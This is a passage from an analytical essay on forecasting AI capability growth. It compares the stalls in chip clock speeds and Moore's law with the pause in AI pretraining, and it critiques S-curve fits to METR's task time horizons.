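The planners forecast transistor counts much better than clock speeds. In one document from 2005, they forecast that a high-performance processor in 2020 would have 17.7 billion transistors and a 73.1-gigahertz clock. Apple's M1, a laptop chip released in 2020, had 16 billion transistors and ran at 3.2 gigahertz. The comparison is rough because the M1 also contains a graphics processor, but the transistor forecast was nearly right, while the clock speed forecast was too high by a factor of more than 20.

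### Amdahl's law and the cost to software writers

Extra cores speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If that part takes up a share p of the running time on one core, Amdahl's law gives the speedup on n cores:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 90 of those seconds are spent on work that can run in parallel. On 16 cores, that work takes 5.6 seconds and the rest still takes 10, so the program finishes in 15.6 seconds, or 6.4 times faster. Even with unlimited cores it would still need the 10 seconds, so it can never run more than 10 times faster.

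| Parallel share | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |

Most programs in 2004 could use only one core. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Sutter (2004) told programmers they had been getting a free lunch, because each new processor had made their old programs faster. He wrote that most programs would now need a significant redesign to benefit fully from new chips. Two 3-gigahertz cores would not perform like one 6-gigahertz core, because cores spend time coordinating and waiting for one another. Sutter also warned that parallel programs were hard to write and that some problems could not be divided at all.

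Redesigning a program could make it much faster. A matrix multiplication (a calculation on large grids of numbers) written in C ran about 1,300 times faster on the same Intel chip after programmers spread it over several cores, rearranged its use of memory and added special instructions.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but people often use more cores to do a bigger job. If the parallel part of the 100-second program grows 16-fold, one core takes 1,450 seconds and 16 cores still take 100. The speedup is now 14.5 instead of 6.4.

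Graphics processors were built for work that can be split into independent parts, such as calculating the color of each dot in an image. They turned out to suit neural networks too, because training consists mostly of multiplications that do not depend on one another. AlexNet's success on graphics chips in 2012 made parallel computing far more valuable. Google went further with its Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks that it began using in 2015. The chip could do 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, although its clock ran at only 0.7 gigahertz. A forecaster in 2004 who judged extra cores by how much they helped existing programs would have missed what became their most important use.

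### How far the comparison with AI holds

OpenAI's pretraining between 2023 and 2025 resembles clock speed after 2003. In both cases, an input that had driven progress for years stopped delivering gains, and companies shifted resources that were still growing to other uses. Chip makers put transistors into more cores, and OpenAI put computing power into reinforcement learning (RL) and longer answers.

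In both cases the gains after the switch depended on the task. Programs benefited from more cores if programmers could divide the work, and models benefited most from RL on tasks whose answers a computer could check. Amdahl's law also applies to people who work with AI. If a model makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher works 2.2 times faster overall, and no further speedup of that 60% can raise the figure above 2.5. This could explain some of the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research tasks. But the limit is less firm than for a program, because the next model may be able to do some of the remaining 40%.

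The two switches are less alike in cost. Both moved some of the cost of progress to users, since software companies had to rewrite their programs and AI users pay for longer answers every time. But rewriting programs takes skilled labor, while AI users can just pay more, and the price of a given level of AI capability falls quickly.

The drivers also interact differently in chips and AI. Cores on the same chip share a limited power supply, so adding more of them often means running each one more slowly. Pretraining and RL also share limited computing power, but a company that returns to pretraining can improve its results from RL as well.

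The most important difference between the two stalls is their cause. Chip designers faced a physical limit that they could write down as a formula, and two decades of engineering have not brought back the old growth in clock speeds. Nobody identified a comparable limit behind the pause in pretraining. The minimum possible loss on text cannot have caused it, because OpenAI's loss later fell well below the level at which it had paused. High costs and failed training runs are better explanations, and companies can overcome both.

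A forecaster who relied on the chip analogy in early 2025 would have expected RL to replace pretraining permanently, and would have been proved wrong within about a year. The analogy helps predict how unevenly a new driver's gains will be spread, but a forecaster needs separate evidence of a hard limit before concluding that the old driver is finished.

### Which measure to extrapolate

A forecaster in 2003 should have extrapolated the number of transistors per chip, then estimated how much of each kind of work could use them in parallel. Chip makers could move transistors from one driver to another, so growth in their number did not depend on clock speeds. But the count alone was a poor guide to how fast any particular program would run. If makers turned the extra transistors into 16 cores, a program that was 99% parallel would run about 14 times faster, while one that was half parallel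 would run less than twice as fast. The same hardware forecast therefore leads to very different speed forecasts for a film studio and for a company with an old accounting program.

In AI, pretraining loss is most like clock speed, because it tracks one driver and can stay flat while capability rises. The number of tokens per answer has the same weakness. Total computing power is the nearest equivalent to transistor count, since companies can move it between pretraining, RL and inference. But it is a less reliable guide than transistor count, because better methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of computing power produces.

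Forecasters of AI progress should therefore measure results at a fixed cost, such as the length of task that models can complete for a set fraction of a person's pay. Redwood Research's calculation with capped spending comes close to this. Forecasters should also keep separate records for tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgment, just as a forecaster in 2003 needed separate estimates for parallel programs and ordinary ones.

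Single drivers are still worth tracking for early warning. Clock speeds flattened in early 2003, and Sutter observed almost two years later that most people had only recently noticed. A software company tracking clock speeds could have used that time to start rewriting its programs.

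## Choosing between the overall trend and the limits of its parts

A top-down forecast extends the overall trend in capability, while a bottom-up forecast adds up what each driver can still deliver. The two often disagree. In 2025, for example, the limit on RL compute pointed to a slowdown, while the trend in time horizons pointed to continued growth. Bottom-up forecasters of computer chip progress often correctly identified which part of the trend would run out, but they repeatedly predicted the end of the whole trend too early.

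### The two arguments

The top-down argument runs as follows:

1. The overall trend has continued after earlier drivers ran out.
2. Companies want the result and do not mind how they get it, so they move money and researchers to whatever works next.
3. A forecaster can list the limits of today's driver but cannot list methods that nobody has yet tried at scale.
4. A forecast that counts only known drivers will therefore be too pessimistic on average.

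Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives an example of the third step. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne predicted that computerization would depend on how well programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI learns from examples instead, so the limit stopped mattering. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander adds that AI companies already have proposals for new methods but no reason to risk them while the current one works. If scaling stalled, he would expect a few months of confusion before progress resumed where it had stopped.

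The bottom-up argument starts from the causes of the trend:

1. A trend line summarizes past measurements and has no force of its own.
2. The line rose because particular inputs grew, and each of those inputs has a limit.
3. When the current driver reaches its limit, the trend continues only if a successor arrives in time and delivers about as much.
4. Nobody has identified that successor, so a forecaster should not assume one.

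A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 forum post, compares blind extrapolation to driving 100 meters towards a wall and expecting to drive another 100 when the wall is now 10 meters away. Trends do sometimes stop because the next technology never arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, air speed records rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

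The disagreement is mainly about how likely a successor is to arrive in time. Alexander recommends that forecasters who do not know how likely this is use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

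That figure depends on the starting date. For the faster pace since 2024, which is about two years old, it is 50%. The forum commenter also objects that Lindy's law fails for share prices, where buying last year's winners does not reliably beat the market. Lindy's law is a reasonable default for someone with no other information, but a forecaster who knows something about the drivers can do better.

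### How the parts of Moore's law ran out

Gordon Moore based his first forecast only on the overall trend. In 1965 the most complex chips had about 60 components, and the number had doubled every year since 1959. Moore assumed the doubling would continue for ten more years and predicted about 65,000 components by 1975. His forecast was within about a factor of two, since Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components by then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

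In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled trying the bottom-up method in 1975. He divided the growth into three parts. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) gives the yearly factors as 1.20 from larger chips, 1.25 from finer features and 1.33 from cleverer design, which multiply to 2. Cleverer design had removed unused space, and the newest memory chips had none left. Without further gains from design, the other two factors multiply to 1.5 a year, a doubling about every 20 months.

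Moore predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years starting in about 1980. He expected the old pace to continue for a while because he knew that Intel was developing more memory chips of the new type. Those chips never went on sale as memory because radiation from their packaging corrupted the data. The pace slowed immediately, to a doubling about every 18 months by Semiconductor Digest's estimate. Moore had correctly identified the part that was running out, but his inside knowledge of future products made his timing worse.

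Doering explained in about 2004 that the capacity of DRAM, a computer's main memory, used to quadruple every three years, with larger chips and smaller components contributing about equally. Chips later stopped growing. If components had kept shrinking at the old rate, capacity would have quadrupled only every six years. It quadrupled every four because components shrank faster, which made up for about half of the lost growth.

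### Why the end of the trend kept moving

The many failed predictions about optical lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon, show how a limit can look physical when it is not. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced these predictions back to 1977. Engineers used a standard formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens and the light-sensitive coating. In the late 1970s experts expected a wavelength of 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) at best, a numerical aperture of 0.167 and a k of 1. That gave a limit of 1.44 microns.

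The formula was correct, but two of its three inputs were based on current practice. Larger lenses seemed useless because they keep the image sharp over a shorter distance, and chip makers needed a wide margin for error. Chip makers then learned to work with a third of that margin, which allowed apertures of up to 0.50. Better coatings and process control reduced k to 0.5 in research settings. Together, these changes lowered the limit at the same wavelength to 0.24 microns, a sixth of the original figure. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but optical machines still dominated production in 1994.

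Moore admitted in 1995 that he had been among those who expected conventional optics to fail at about one micron. By then he could not see past 0.18 microns. In 2003 Semiconductor Digest predicted that optical lithography would meet the industry's needs for the foreseeable future. Researchers at Intel, however, predicted that chips would reach physical limits one or two generations after 2018, according to prostoalex's Slashdot post *Intel Researchers See Moore's Law Becoming Obsolete* (2003). PwC's *Moore's law no more* reports that Brian Krzanich, a later Intel chief executive, said he had seen the "advertised death" of Moore's law at least four times.

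The pessimists were partly right, because growth did slow. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* reports a slowdown across the industry since about 2010. In 2022 the heads of Nvidia and Intel still disagreed about whether the law was dead. A forecaster who had expected growth to slow gradually would have done better than one who expected it to stop abruptly or continue at the same rate.

### The data shortage and the pretraining wall

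In 2024 skeptics made two bottom-up arguments about AI. The first was that developers were running out of text. The obvious sources of more text were small compared with the 15 trillion tokens that leading models already used. YouTube, for example, has about 150 billion minutes of video. If a third of that were continuous speech at 150 words a minute, transcripts would provide about 10 trillion tokens, many of them repetitive or low-quality.

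The second argument was that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, trace its sudden popularity to press reports in late 2024 about disappointing training runs. An essay in Fortune (2025) compared scaling laws to Moore's law, since both are observations that might not hold forever. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to expect scaling laws to fail early, because Moore's law held for decades.

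| Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will run short of good text | Unresolved, but text limited progress less than expected |
| Larger pretraining runs will bring little improvement | Largely right for OpenAI until February 2026, then wrong |
| Capability will therefore stall | Wrong, because capability scores rose faster |

The data forecasts counted tokens, but Patel and Han's small experiments suggest that better text can make up for some of a shortage. RL also depends more on practice problems than on new text. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think companies may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate through their own actions. Companies have not published enough about their training data to show how far this has already happened.

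Narayanan and colleagues, who looked for the next driver of progress as well as the limits of the old one, did better than either camp. They thought it was too early to say that scaling was over, and they expected longer answers to bring rapid but uneven gains.

Fitting a curve with a ceiling did not help forecast METR's time horizons. Alexander describes how a team from Wharton, a business school, fitted several curves to them in early 2026 and predicted that growth would level off, but the next AI model exceeded the prediction.

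### How forecast errors grow

Moore's law is a single case, and people remember it because it lasted. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation on technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer. They started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. From many past dates, they made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each based on the previous five yearly changes, and compared them with the actual costs.

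Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. In an ordinary trend line, a surprise this year does not affect next year's forecast. In a random walk it is permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and applies the average past rate. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the expected squared error for a forecast τ years ahead, using m past changes, is

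K² × (τ + τ² / m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the underlying rate, and it grows faster. Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors grew with the horizon in this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After correcting for this, they forecast the price of solar panels from 33 years of data. Their estimates imply these ranges:

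| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of the starting price | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67% to 122% |
| 2 | 82% | 49% to 137% |
| 10 | 37% | 9% to 153% |

Even with a long record and steady progress, the ten-year range includes a price rise. AI has a much shorter record. When the underlying rate is estimated from four yearly changes, misjudging it accounts for 11% of the expected squared error at six months, 33% at two years and 71% at ten years. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger random shocks, which is another reason to use wide ranges for AI.

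Their results support the top-down method over moderate periods. The records include several breaks in trend, but they were not common or large enough to make the forecasts useless. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, compared these forecasts with ones based on cumulative production and found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Tracking a driver therefore adds little to a forecast while that driver grows steadily.

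The study's main weakness is its choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond used each full record to decide which technologies were improving, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. They dropped nuclear power, whose costs rose. The success rate for a technology whose future is unknown is therefore probably lower than the study suggests. US experts also underestimated nuclear costs by a factor of about three for decades, so experts who study a technology closely are not always too pessimistic.

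### Why the total might stay smooth

Researchers may keep progress steady by fixing the most common failures first. Suppose a model makes one type of mistake once per hour of work, a second type once every two hours, a third once every four hours, and so on. Together these add up to two mistakes an hour. If each new release eliminates the two most common types, the total falls to one mistake every two hours after the first release and one every eight hours after the second. Each release lets the model complete tasks about four times as long, whether the fixes come from pretraining, RL or better tools. Growth would speed up if a new method let researchers fix more types per release. Nobody has measured whether real mistakes follow this pattern.

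The variation in many small improvements can also average out. If a year's progress is the sum of 100 independent gains, and each typically varies by half its average size, the total typically varies by only 5%. With four gains, it varies by 25%. Genewein and colleagues attribute most improvement in algorithms to many small changes. If most of it came from two large changes instead, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, averaging explains much less of the trend's steadiness.

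Companies can also change their spending in response to a slowdown. Mollick (2006) describes how chip companies based production goals on Moore's law, which helped make its predictions come true. Semiconductor Digest calls the law "an act of will". AI companies have similar reasons to keep up with rivals, and OpenAI moved resources to RL when pretraining brought too little improvement for the money.

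This response has a limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these give growth of about 11-fold a year. If investment stopped growing, combined growth would fall to 4.5-fold, which is 38% slower on a logarithmic scale. Moore made a similar calculation in 1995. Chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and were on trend to reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He concluded that growth had to slow and that money might limit progress as much as physics.

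### When smoothness comes from selection

The best score across all companies can rise steadily even when each company's progress is uneven. Suppose company A's best scores in three successive years are 120, 120 and 140, and company B's are 100, 130 and 130. The best score overall is then 120, 130 and 140, rising by 10 each year, although each company had a year without progress.

The choice of tests can have a similar effect. Evaluators retire tests that models have mastered and have little use for tests on which every model scores zero. The remaining tests are those on which models are currently improving, so an index may never include abilities that have stalled at a low level.

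Moore's law appeared to outlive its drivers partly because people changed what they measured. Moore first counted components, and later analysts counted transistors. Semiconductor Digest noted that by 2003 the number of transistors per chip had fallen behind the historical pace, but it argued that the law was alive because transistors were still shrinking. Moore remarked that the name had come to cover almost anything that formed a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

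The selection of tests and companies cannot fully explain the smooth trend. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr writes that the pace of improvement is similar across very different types of task, including some that models still do badly, such as operating a computer by sight. Selection also cannot explain why capability rises at all. Because of selection, however, a forecaster should fix the tests and the list of companies in advance, and should treat a smooth historical line as weaker evidence of a smooth future than it appears.

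### A rule for combining the methods

The right balance depends on how likely the main driver is to change before the forecast date. If the chance of a switch is 50% in three years, as past switches suggest, it is about 11% in six months, 37% in two years and 90% in ten years. The limits of today's driver matter most in forecasts of about two years. In six months, that driver will almost certainly still matter, but it is unlikely to have reached a limit. In ten years, its limits will probably be irrelevant because something else will be driving progress.

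| Horizon | Overall trend | Limits of today's drivers | Limits on money, chips and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | About 90% of the weight | About 10% | Rarely matter |
| Two years | About two-thirds | About a third | Check planned spending and construction |
| Ten years | Use the longest comparable record, with a very wide range | Almost no weight | Use as a cap on the forecast |

These weights are judgments, and no study has tested them on AI. Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months on trend, but a bottom-up forecast implies half that pace. Over six months, the trend gives 3.2-fold growth and the bottom-up forecast gives 1.8-fold. Applying the weights to the number of doublings gives 3.0-fold. Over two years, the two methods give about 100-fold and 10-fold, and the weighted forecast is about 47-fold. Over ten years, the trend would turn a 27-hour time horizon into one of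 more than 30 million years, so a forecaster needs a different measure as well as a wider range.

A limit should override the trend only if it applies to every likely driver and still holds after the forecaster changes each assumption that merely describes current practice. The lithography limit fails this test because lenses and coatings could improve. The shortage of text fails because companies could use better text or train in other ways. A limit on spending passes because an industry that spends 0.5% of world output and increases its spending 2.5-fold a year would need more than all of today's output within six years. The maximum score on a benchmark also passes, though it limits only that measure.

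When one driver of progress reaches a real limit, the forecast pace should fall, but by less than that driver's contribution. After cleverer chip design ran out in 1975, other drivers made up about a fifth of the lost growth. When DRAM chips stopped getting larger, faster miniaturization made up about half. Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points a year, and 5 of those points come from a driver that is about to stop. The chip cases suggest a new pace of 8 to 9.5 points, rather than the 7 that the other drivers contribute now. OpenAI's experience after 2023 suggests even this range may be too low, because its scores rose faster after its pretraining gains stalled.

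## Modelling progress as a series of S-curves

A forecaster can represent both the overall trend and the limits of individual drivers by giving each driver its own S-curve and combining the curves. The total can rise steadily for decades, even though each curve eventually levels off, as long as new drivers keep appearing.

### Building the stack

The usual S-curve is the logistic:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

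K is the ceiling, m is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling, and r sets the steepness. The curve's percentage growth rate is r × (1 − f/K), so it starts close to r, falls to half of r at the midpoint and then approaches zero. The absolute gain per year is largest at the midpoint, which is the curve's inflection point, and shrinks after that.

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve relating performance to compute in reinforcement learning (RL). If a company multiplies its RL compute by the same factor every year, that curve becomes a logistic in time. Nearly all the improvement in their longest run fell within a hundredfold range of compute. A company crosses that range in eight months if its RL compute grows tenfold every four months, but needs more than three years if its RL compute grows fourfold a year. The steepness of a driver's curve over time therefore depends partly on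 how fast companies increase spending.

A forecaster can build a stack of S-curves by measuring capability in orders of magnitude and adding together one logistic curve for each driver. If each driver adds one order of magnitude and successive midpoints are two years apart, the long-run pace is half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold.

The steepness of the S-curves changes only how smooth the growth looks. If each driver takes a year to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, capability grows 6.3-fold in the year around a midpoint and only 1.6-fold in the year between two midpoints. If each driver takes four years, the curves overlap so much that capability grows about 3.2-fold every year, and a chart of the total shows no sign of separate drivers.

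If the next driver and all later ones arrive a year late, capability ends up half an order of magnitude below the old trend and stays there. If only the next driver is late, the shortfall disappears once that driver has delivered its gain. A forecaster who expects a delay therefore has to decide whether it will also delay the later drivers.

### Adding gains or multiplying them

Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying capability, so if two drivers each make a model's time horizon ten times longer, together they make it 100 times longer.

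If each driver instead adds a fixed number of hours, percentage growth slows over time. Suppose every driver adds 10 hours and a new one arrives every two years. The second driver doubles the time horizon from 10 hours to 20, but the tenth raises it from 90 to 100, a gain of only 11%. Growth could stay exponential only if each driver added far more hours than the one before.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a real example of gains from several sources multiplying together. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold fall. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to particular hardware 2.5 and better data 8. It argues that tuning has a ceiling, since a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity. If tuning stopped contributing and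 the other three continued at the same pace, costs would fall about a seventh more slowly on a logarithmic scale.

Real drivers don't always multiply so neatly. RL and repeated attempts, for example, overlap, so their combined gain is smaller than the product.

### A model of base ability and reasoning

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied the multiplicative approach to METR's time horizons. This is the Wharton forecast that Scott Alexander criticized. They argue that base models improved exponentially until larger training runs became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the total rising. Their model is

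h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is a model's time horizon and d is its release date. The function b describes the base model, r describes reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of their contributions. For a model without reasoning, r is zero and only the base part remains. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning needs a strong base model.

They used the 15 models that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For b and r, they tried logistic curves, exponential curves and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials). With logistic curves, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then leveled off.

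Ge and colleagues also fitted one logistic curve to the 15 time horizons, without separating base ability from reasoning. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. METR had reported in its original paper that the inflection point of such a curve was in the distant future.

### A theorem about products of S-curves

Ge and colleagues support their model with a theorem about k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and midpoints a distance α apart:

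f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here x is time, and α must be at least 2. The theorem describes three periods:

- Up to x = 0, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), give or take a factor of five.
- Between x = 0 and the last midpoint, f is roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²), so its growth rate keeps falling.
- After the last midpoint, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

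Each curve contributes its full growth rate until its midpoint and almost nothing afterwards. With three curves whose midpoints are four units apart, f therefore grows roughly like e^(3x) at first, like e^(2x) after the first midpoint, and like e^x after the second, then levels off after the third.

The theorem is correct, but it provides little support for the forecast. Any product of a fixed number of curves with ceilings has a ceiling, so the plateau follows from fixing the number of drivers at k. The theorem also assumes that every driver has been growing exponentially since the distant past. Under that assumption, growth can only slow down, which does not match the acceleration of 2024.

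The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more realistic because it has a "1 +" in front of the reasoning term. With the "1 +", the reasoning term has no effect before reasoning arrives, then raises the total, then levels off. Like a driver in the stack, it can speed growth up as well as slow it down.

### What the fit errors can show

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured time horizons. These errors are so large that the horizons must be in minutes, which means the square root of each error gives a typical gap in minutes.

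| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic appears to fit much better than the other curves, but all these errors were measured on the same AI models used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their own statistical models have more parameters than METR's. Fifteen AI models are too few to test the curves well on unseen data, though Epoch AI later ran such a test with other curves and measures.

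Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A curve that misses a five-minute horizon by 20% has a squared error of 1, while a 20% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes has a squared error of about 750. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses would count equally. METR fitted its exponential on a logarithmic scale, so scoring in minutes puts that exponential at a disadvantage.

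The table also compares models fitted in different ways. The base-and-reasoning model's error is seven times larger than the single logistic's, even though it should fit at least as well, because it becomes a single logistic when the reasoning term shrinks to zero. Ge and colleagues fitted the single logistic to the time horizons themselves, but fitted the larger model to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The errors therefore depend on the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve, and Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair.

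The estimate for reasoning is based on especially little data. At most seven of the 15 models could reason at length, and all seven were released within 14 months. The estimated inflection point is more than six months after the last of these releases.

### How the forecasts turned out

The single logistic implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which was in June 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates for the leading models around that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have passed through about 100 minutes in June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

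Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling, with a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR added the model to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 19 December 2025, but the paper by Ge and colleagues, dated 9 February 2026, leaves it out. A curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes would miss Opus 4.5 by at least 90 minutes, which alone would raise the mean squared error from 27 to more than 500.

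METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the same page eleven days after the date on the paper. In March, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, but even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found no bend in a separate set of machine-learning tasks. One exponential curve, doubling about every five months, fitted the results from June 2023 to February 2026 well, although language models had estimated how long the tasks would take people.

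The forecast with separate base and reasoning curves did better because it allowed growth to continue into 2026. Its plateau was probably around 12 hours. If time horizons had grown from GPT-5's level at METR's original trend of doubling every seven months, they would have reached about six hours by June 2026, when the reasoning curve was due to reach its midpoint. After that, the reasoning curve could at most double the total, and the base curve was already well past its midpoint.

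Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, more than twice that plateau. METR's original trend, extended from GPT-5, was also too low, at about 11 hours.

The 27-hour figure alone does not refute the plateau. METR had changed its tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that all the horizons could be too high by a factor of 2.3, which would reduce 27 hours to about 12. The doubling time of about 3.6 months is better evidence because scaling all the horizons equally would not change it. If the trend had flattened from July, as forecast, a slowdown should have been clear by November, though only a few months of models are available to test this.

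The model also looks wrong about base ability. It has base ability follow a logistic curve with an inflection point in November 2024, after which growth can only slow, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster in February 2026. A direct test would need time horizons for recent models that answer without reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates 7.2 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the range runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit, which is too wide to show whether base ability has leveled off.

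METR does not appear to have answered the paper directly, but it explains on its results page why it does not use logistic curves. METR considers them a poor fit because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. That is a weak objection to the single logistic, which fitted its 15 models closely. A much stronger objection, which METR also makes, is that the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

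In the first version of their paper, Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative and said that continued exponential growth was plausible too. A later version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that the aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast. It also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The first version proposed testing which model predicts new data better, and so far the exponential model has done so.

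### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose an invented AI system has time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes at half-yearly intervals. Two logistic curves fit these readings to within 2%, where n is the number of half-years since the first reading:

Low ceiling: h = 200 / (1 + 200 / 2.04^n)

High ceiling: h = 20,000 / (1 + 20,000 / 2^n)

| Reading | Measured | Ceiling of 200 minutes | Ceiling of 20,000 minutes |
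|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3rd | 4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 5th | 16 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| 6th | | 30 | 32 |
| 7th | | 53 | 64 |
| 8th | | 85 | 127 |
| 9th | | 120 | 253 |
| 13th | | 193 | 3,400 |

One curve's ceiling is 100 times as high as the other's, but the curves differ by less than 1% at the fifth reading and by about 6% at the sixth. A logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to f/K, the share of the ceiling it has reached. At the fifth reading, the curve with the lower ceiling has reached only 8% of it, and a slightly higher starting growth rate offsets the slowdown. With typical measurement errors, a forecaster could not confidently tell the curves apart until about the eighth reading, when the one with the lower ceiling is close to its inflection point.

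Waiting for the inflection point is necessary to estimate the ceiling, but not always enough. The single logistic fitted to METR's data seemed to have passed its inflection point, yet its ceiling was still far too low. The percentage growth rate provides a useful check, because in a true logistic it should have fallen to half its initial value by the inflection point. METR's doubling times had become shorter, which means the growth rate had risen.

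Forecasters in other fields have also been too quick to predict that a trend would level off. Astral Codex Ten describes a series of official forecasts that growth in solar power would level off, but it continued at the same rate. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilize in countries where they kept falling.

Time horizons can also keep growing even if ability has a ceiling. Suppose a long task consists of one-hour steps, and the model has to get every step right. If it succeeds at 90% of steps, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 6.6 hours. At 99%, the task length for the same chance rises to 69 hours, and at 99.9% to 693 hours. The success rate can follow an S-curve towards 100% while the time horizon grows without limit. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others that makes this argument, although their own model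 puts the ceiling on the time horizon itself.

METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, describes a related argument that growth in these horizons should eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. METR adds that there is little data on how fast this speed-up would be, and that one well-known model of AI timelines is highly sensitive to it. A forecaster can therefore predict either a plateau or explosive growth from similar early data, depending on which quantity the S-curve describes.

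### Counting the drivers a forecast needs

Ge and colleagues are right that continued exponential growth assumes new breakthroughs. Their model has no term for a third driver, so it estimates only how far capability could rise if base models and reasoning followed the fitted curves and no other driver emerged. Even that estimate is uncertain, because progress from an existing driver can resume, as it did with pretraining, and a better base model can raise the limit on what RL can achieve.

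A forecaster can use the same method to work out how much progress has to come from unidentified drivers. Suppose a trend forecast has time horizons growing tenfold a year for two years, from 27 hours to 2,700, which is two orders of magnitude. The forecaster estimates that pretraining can still add 0.5 orders of magnitude, RL 0.4 and longer answers 0.3, for a total of 1.2. These known drivers would take the time horizon to about 430 hours, and unidentified drivers would have to supply the remaining sixfold increase. Anyone who accepts the trend forecast has to explain where that missing 0.8 will come from, while a critic can say which of these numbers is too high.

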